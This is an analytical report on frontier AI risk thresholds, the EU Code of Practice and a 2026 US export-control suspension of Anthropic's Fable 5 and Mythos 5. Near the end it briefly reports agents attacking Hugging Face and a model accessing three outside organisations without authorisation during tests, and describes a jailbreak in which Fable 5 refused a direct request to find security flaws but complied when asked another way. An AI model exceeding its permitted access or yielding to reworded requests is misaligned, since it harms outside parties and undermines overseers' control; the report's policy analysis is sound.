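### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies first state what probability and severity of harm they would accept. They would then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit, and use those abilities as capability thresholds. This way, companies would not have to estimate the risk of every model. They would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure abilities more reliably than risk.

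Suppose the regulator keeps her limit of one attack with 50 or more deaths per 5,000 years. She believes that 200 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and that without AI each has a 1 in 4 million chance of success. The limit allows each a 1 in a million chance, so a model could multiply their chances by four before the risk reached the limit. She might set the capability threshold at a threefold uplift, to leave a margin, and test models against it in controlled trials.

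| People who try each year | Highest chance of success the limit allows | Uplift the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 40 times |
| 200 | 1 in a million | 4 times |
| 2,000 | 1 in 10 million | None: the risk is over the limit without AI |

The answer ranges from 40 to zero, depending on a number that nobody knows well. This is the main reason Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. The calculation is still useful because it makes the assumptions visible. Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable when it tested Claude Opus 4. If it had published a table like this one, outsiders could have debated how many attackers it assumed.

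*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives several other reasons to state a limit. A limit would let a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and would make it harder to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. The company could also replace one safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stayed below the limit. However, a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and general-purpose models have so many uses that it is difficult to weigh their benefits against their harms.

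Companies would also be setting the limit for themselves. Behrens and Özcan, of the Centre for Future Generations, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet the standard, and inspectors check. In AI they found mostly voluntary commitments that define dangers and responses loosely. California and the EU have since added legal duties, but neither has set an acceptable probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the limit, but they want companies to start experimenting without waiting for them.

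The older industries often adopted safety rules only after accidents. Behrens and Özcan point out that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed. The NRC likewise set its safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident. An AI limit adopted before a disaster would be unusual, and whoever set it would lack the political pressure and data that a disaster provides.

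### Estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, try to improve the estimates. They want regulators to identify the point where risk becomes intolerable before the harm is widespread. They found that the cyber thresholds AI companies had published generally lacked probabilities. Many depended on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes. A few had numbers. Magic, an AI developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or \$1 billion in damage. An early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity, but a later version dropped it. These figures describe an ability or a harm, but not the probability that the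 harm will happen.

Jackson and colleagues propose to calculate that chance with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the variables that influence one another. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Suppose an attack has two steps, breaking into a company's network and then spreading through it. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. Averaged over everyone, each step works 50% of the time, and somebody who assumed the steps were independent would conclude that 25% of attacks succeed. But the people who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. The correct figure is

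$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41.$$

If a model raises unskilled attackers' success rate to 50% at each step, the total becomes 53%. Analysts can use the network to convert test results on how much a model helps novices into a change in the number of successful attacks. They can also add defences as variables and update the network when new evidence arrives.

In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Attack data would supply few of these, so experts would have to estimate many of the rest. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to a new attack and attackers then responding to the defence.

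Jackson and colleagues compare this method with one that starts from particular attack scenarios. In the second method, analysts estimate how often people attempt each attack, how likely each step is to work and how much damage follows, then ask experts how a model's benchmark scores should change those estimates. Its developers have also tried replacing some of the experts with language models, which is cheap but needs checking against human judgement. Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop of 22 specialists on such methods and reports no agreement on which is the state of the art.

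Both methods look most promising for common crimes. In early 2025 one criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. Phishing, which Jackson and colleagues chose for their case study, is more common still. If a network predicts a 20% rise in successful phishing, analysts can check the prediction after a year, although incident records seldom show whether AI was involved. An estimate of a 1 in 5,000 chance of a deadly attack on a power grid may be based on equally careful reasoning, but nobody will find out in time whether it was right.

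### Whether estimates of catastrophe are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude from problems like these that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer counts similar cases, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of an AI that could destroy humanity. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to rely on the judgement of forecasters, but we can test their skill only on events that happen fairly often. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on everybody need a better justification than such estimates.

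By the rule of three, a short record without accidents is weak evidence that they are very rare. Suppose one forecaster expects an event with 50 deaths once every 1,000 model-years, and another expects one every 10,000. The chance of seeing no such event in 300 model-years is 74% if the first forecaster is right and 97% if the second is. A clean record would hardly help anyone choose between them, although their estimates differ tenfold.

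The usual reply is that a government that refuses to give a number still acts on one. In the break-even example from the start of the report, restricting the model is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 2%. An official who declines to discuss probabilities still has to allow or restrict the model, and allowing it makes sense only if the probability is below 2%. Refusing to state a number only makes it harder for others to criticise the one he is using.

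This reply correctly shows that decisions imply probabilities, but it doesn't improve anyone's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that governments should prefer measures that are worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That is good advice where such measures exist, but it doesn't help an official who must decide whether a company may publish the weights of a model that is good at tasks involving pathogens. Different experts' estimates lead to opposite decisions, and she can't wait for them to converge.

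A government can set a limit on risk without any data, because a limit states how much risk people are willing to bear. The argument about unreliable probabilities is therefore an objection to estimates of risk, not to limits. Established practice even requires setting the limit first. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe standard risk management as a process that begins by setting criteria for acceptable risk and only later analyses the risk. They warn that emerging practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with that process.

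With a stated limit, developers would at least know what they have to show. The regulator would also need a rule for inconclusive evidence, like the one under which Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and somebody independent to estimate the risk. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Some questioned whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all. Until the methods improve, a numerical limit is probably best used in the modest way that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend, because an official limit that automatically allowed or banned models would mostly benefit whoever produced the most convenient estimate.

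### Who bears the risk, and whether benefits can offset it

The HSE lets an employer expose a worker to ten times the risk that it may impose on a member of the public. The HSE's framework combines two moral ideas that often conflict. Everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so benefits do not normally justify a risk above the upper limit. Below that limit, the HSE compares benefits with costs.

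The economist Charles Jones applies only the second idea to AI. In his model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate $g$ but carries a yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as many years as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. It should stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $c$ is consumption compared with today's, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States $v$ is now about 6. As people grow richer, each further gain in consumption means less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so $v$ rises until it reaches the stopping point.

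Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk, $g/\delta$, is 10. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to consumption (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
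| Falls with the square of consumption | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

In the first case, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. In the second, which is also a common assumption in economics, it stops after less than five years. If the yearly risk is 2%, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start in either case. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives as well as making them richer, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

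The HSE's upper limit would rule out all of this, because an extinction risk of 1% a year is 100 times the risk it allows anyone to impose on a member of the public, and normally no amount of growth would justify exceeding it. Jones treats humanity as one person deciding about her own life, but a few companies would make the decision, and much of the danger would fall on people who had no say and might receive little of the growth. This is a strong reason to have an upper limit for AI. However, limits also lead to deaths when they block something useful. The HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more. If AI could prevent large numbers of deaths from disease, a regulator who ignored that benefit would protect people from AI but leave them exposed to those diseases.

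### What the public would accept

Surveys are little help in setting the number. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence did not establish what probability of disaster Americans would accept. Schuett and colleagues asked experts how to justify a threshold. Of the nine methods listed, basing risk limits on people's preferences seems to have been the least popular. The experts preferred threat models and cost-benefit analysis.

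Older research suggests that people don't have one level of acceptable risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities and concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, and respondents thought many familiar technologies were too dangerous as they were, so people's behaviour had been a poor guide to what they found acceptable.

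British experience supports the same conclusion. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay. HSE says the historic risk of such activities was low, and that regulators normally reserved licensing for dangerous work such as making explosives. But a public consultation supported licensing, which began in 1996. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, a risk below HSE's lowest threshold, but it still caused concern because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

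In both cases the public objected to who was at risk and who was to blame, as well as to the odds. People are likely to object to frontier AI on the first two grounds, since the risk is involuntary and the companies that impose it profit from it. A limit copied from chemical plants could therefore be looser than the public wants, even if the average risk were the same. Before choosing a limit, a government could ask people about a specific model, giving them an estimate of its dangers and an account of its benefits, much as the Canvey Island reports gave Parliament a specific place to consider. That would be easier to answer than a poll question about the acceptable probability of catastrophe.

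## The EU Code of Practice, under which developers choose the acceptable level of risk

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the developer of a powerful general-purpose model decides what level of risk is acceptable, explains its choice to the European Commission's AI Office, and keeps the model off the market if its risk exceeds that level. The EU has no limit on AI risk comparable to the HSE's limit for chemical plants. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies.

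The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which a model is presumed to pose if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The rules on acceptable risk are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, had earlier co-written *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which recommended that companies state an acceptable level of risk and derive capability thresholds from it. The chapter requires capability thresholds but lets companies set them without stating a numerical level of acceptable risk.

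### From identifying a risk to withholding a model

A company that signs the chapter commits to a sequence of steps before it releases a model:

1. Identify the risks. Every company must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as dangers to infrastructure or democracy, and write scenarios for each risk it finds.
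2. Analyse them. The company tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. Set acceptance criteria. For each of the four mandatory risks, the company defines tiers, which are levels of risk measured at least partly by what the model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also has to justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.
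4. Add a safety margin. This allows for later improvements to the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that users get round.
5. Decide. The company may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
6. If the risk is not acceptable, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and go through the assessment again.

The chapter's preamble endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". From this it concludes only that developers should extrapolate from trends in research and adoption when they look for risks. The fifth step is more precautionary, because a developer that cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable may not go ahead. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also judges whether it has met that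 burden.

The AI Office reviews a company's reasoning, but the company does not need its approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system. The company must adopt its framework, the document containing its criteria, at least two weeks before release and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. This gives the Office at least a week to read a new framework, but it may not receive the report justifying a particular model until the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

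### One model through the sequence

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at biology. It could start from a template framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the chapter, but it would have to fill in the placeholders itself. The table shows two ways to do so, with the numbers from the last section's example, in which 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon.

| Step | With numbers | Without a stated risk |
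|---|---|---|
| Identify | 200 people a year try, each with a 1 in 4 million chance of success without AI | Malicious novices might seek the model's help |
| Analyse | A trial finds that the model doubles their chances, so the yearly probability of an attack rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The model scores 70% on a virology test, and the risk is "moderate" |
| Set criteria | A probability of up to 1 in 5,000 a year is acceptable, so the top tier begins at a fourfold uplift | The top tier begins at a score of 80% |
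| Add a margin | Multiply the uplift by 1.5 because tests may understate it, and by 1.2 for later improvements, which gives 3.6 | Experts consider a gap of ten points appropriate |
| Decide | 3.6 is below 4, so release | 70% is below 80%, so release |

Both versions could plausibly satisfy the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the third step as a duty to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, but only the tier has to be measurable, and a test score is enough for that. The AI Office can challenge the assumption of 200 attackers by asking where it came from, but it would find the word "moderate" much harder to challenge.

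Numbers do not remove the need for judgement. If a more cautious company multiplied by 1.5 for later improvements instead of 1.2, it would get 4.5 and have to hold the model back. The chapter says nothing more exact about the size of the margin than that it should be "appropriate". The second company could then add safeguards. If these stopped half of the attackers from getting any help, the average uplift would fall to

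$$0.5 \times 4.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.75,$$

and it could release the model. A universal jailbreak would put the figure back to 4.5, so the company would also need a margin for that.

### How companies have defined acceptable risk

In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks that it revised in 2026. SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that the company had not mentioned the subject, and 50% meant that it had a structured approach with important gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

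| Company | Overall score | Score for defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | Below 10% |

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, and no company expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

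The companies scored even lower on consultation. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance, including from the public, on their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. The Code does little to change this. A company must describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it could comply by saying that they do not. The Code lists surveys and interviews with ordinary people only as optional ways to gather information.

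The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard. They assessed what companies had written rather than their conduct. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The scores do not measure compliance with EU law either, since Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 that the researchers did not score. Even so, the missing probabilities are striking, because a company could have supplied one in a sentence.

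Some frameworks became vaguer during the assessment. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, it removed the example and the dates in a new version, leaving only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google has signed the Code, which requires measurable tiers. It may have given the AI Office a more exact definition, but the public cannot check, because companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

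The new version also allowed Google DeepMind to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. This creates the same moving baseline that made NTIA's approach to open models unreliable. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft have a similar weakness, because they exempt any model less capable than the best open-weight one.

### Who signed

By September 2026, the whole Code had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

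Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that they do. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta refused to sign but had the highest score for defining a risk tolerance, so refusal is a poor guide to how precisely a company describes the harm it wants to prevent.

### Reasonableness and residual risk

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are more explicit about acceptable risk. Under Article 9, the developer has to reduce the residual risk until it can be "judged to be acceptable". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets this as a standard of reasonableness. The developer must anticipate foreseeable misuse and take precautions until the burden of further ones would grossly outweigh their benefit, much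 as the HSE requires of a chemical plant. The developer must also keep up with the state of the art, so a risk that is acceptable today may no longer be acceptable once somebody finds a way to reduce it.

Article 9 does not govern general-purpose models themselves, but the Code uses similar terms, including "appropriate" and "state of the art". It defines "state of the art" more strictly, as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company therefore cannot excuse weak tests by showing that its rivals' tests are just as weak.

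A standard of reasonableness helps less when even the best safeguards leave a large risk. Teichmann writes that a system should stay off the market if state-of-the-art measures cannot make its risk acceptable. But he also suggests that a developer might call a risk acceptable because nobody yet knows how to reduce it further. These statements conflict unless risk above some level is unacceptable however good the safeguards are. The HSE has such a limit, but the EU has none for AI, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that is too dangerous.

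### Whether fixed numbers would be premature

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. It proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then sample an AI system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without needing to see its inner workings.

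This is practical for some systems. By the rule of three, 3 million random tests without a failure would show that a system fails less than once in a million tries, and a computer can run that many. Levy and Perl demonstrate their own method on an automatic braking system. But the method does not cover deliberate attacks, and somebody trying to make a weapon does not choose requests at random. The method would be of little use for biological weapons or cyberattacks, although an authority could still set an acceptable probability for those risks.

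The usual defence of leaving out numbers is that nobody yet knows how to calculate them, and the assessment by Stelling and colleagues partly supports this. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that companies have neglected known methods of governance, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. A binding limit would also encourage developers to make convenient assumptions when they estimate risk.

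Newman and colleagues' objection to companies judging their own thresholds also applies to the Code, since each company writes the criteria, chooses the margin and decides whether its model passes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. A company that never states a level can put off that decision until it has seen the test results. The Code makes this harder by requiring companies to set tiers in advance and record why they change any of them. It also expects companies to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

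The defence justifies not imposing a common limit yet, but it doesn't justify letting each company leave its own limit unstated, because a company needs no data to state one. The AI Office could ask every signatory for the probability that its tiers imply and the assumptions behind it. If one company's tiers implied an attack every 500 years and another's every 5,000, the Office would have grounds to question the first company and a starting point for a common limit. The Office can make this comparison better than SaferAI can, because it receives the frameworks without redactions.

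### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents and demand corrective steps as well as evaluate models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan reports that the evaluations can happen before a model is released. The Commission can restrict a model or, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall it.

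The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with an annual turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Models released before 2 August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests were about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading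 answers risks a fine, and the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

The EU AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had already read the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient.

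Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that both happened during the companies' own tests, while the Act mainly regulates models on the market. The Code, which both companies have signed, covers more because signatories also commit to managing risks during development.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The AI Office could use them to check a company's capability tests directly, but it would still need trials with people to check an estimate of uplift.

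## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government restricted a general-purpose AI model by sending a letter to one company. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to cooperate voluntarily and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The European Commission could not restrict such a model until August 2026.

### The executive order of 2 June

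The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

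This is a secret capability threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the test, and avoids telling attackers which abilities worry the government. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on where it is set.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits Trump's adviser David Sacks with keeping licensing out. The clause only stops officials from reading a licensing power into this section, and leaves them whatever powers they have under other laws.

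### Release, shutdown and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and received no objection.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had found a jailbreak, and that at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government then called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity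 weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Trump himself approved cutting off access.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

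| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of companies and government agencies, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. His second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), covered only Mythos 5, so the configuration with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes some sense, because the government knew who the approved users were, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. The department ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

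### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, and that this one had not (S&P Global, 2026).

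Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. Section 744.22(b) of the export rules lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

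BIS had used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Sending a chip abroad is plainly an export, but it is much less clear that a model's answer to a foreigner's question is one, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

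The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sees only answers has not received the technology. The government might reply that people can copy a model by distillation. But the rule does not cover giving someone the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can, with effort, work out the source code from it.

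The order's scope was also new. It turned a rule about military intelligence in a few countries into a ban on every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still finds the legal authority plausible. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so answers that help someone build a tool for cyberattacks might count. That would justify controlling those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards fail to block them. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards fail.

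Nationality was an odd test for this danger, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the letter still allowed Americans to use the model. The letter also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have repaired the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and start-up that makes drafting software for lawyers, has Canadian employees who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in Washington, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5 and arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and to block it in the meantime. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. *Legion LegalTech v. United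 States* therefore ended without settling whether access to a model is an export, and BIS can argue again that it is.

### What Amazon's researchers showed

Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report that prompted the order. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back on sale. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost all the public information was secondhand and that many of its sources had something at stake.

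Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. At the end of the month, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

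Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report, gives a similar account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did related defensive work when they asked another way. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this ordinary work for people who defend software.

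Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, so she is not a fully independent check. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of other specialists signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5's abilities were not unique. But Moussouris wrote that colleagues who shared her view had not yet read the report, so their letter is useful evidence about AI models in general but weak evidence about what Amazon found.

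Sacks described something worse, writing that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Mayer Brown cites public reports that it gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws. But people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that those concerns centred on code demonstrating how a flaw can be exploited, which security teams also use (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). If the report does contain a previously unknown flaw, Anthropic and Moussouris both omitted its most important finding.

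Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do, because the tasks were so easy that every model could do at least some of them. A better test would be whether the jailbreak lets Fable 5 do tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but no outside tester appears to have published a check of that claim.

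### What the government said

Kessler gave the fullest official explanation in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation that supports the order.

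The only account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department shut out users of a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. The two judgments are compatible, since even very strong safeguards could be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model. But the government's case then depends on an assessment that outsiders cannot read.

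Two other reported concerns would have been more serious than Amazon's finding. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that, shortly before the order, a team leader at Britain's AISI had described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. That evidence is thin, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found such a jailbreak. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this. If the group did gain access, the natural response would have been to cut it off, and it is hard to see why the public would have had to lose Fable 5 as well.

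### The case for acting first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless calls the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the conservative course was to stop access at once and judge the technical merits later. Hoefer adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

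Suppose that on the Friday evening an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the jailbreak opens up all of Mythos 5's abilities. If it does, each day of public access does ten times as much harm as a day's shutdown. A day's shutdown then prevents twice as much expected harm as it causes, so he should order it even though the jailbreak is probably harmless. If tests over the weekend lower the probability to 5%, another day's shutdown prevents only half as much expected harm as it causes, and he should lift the order.

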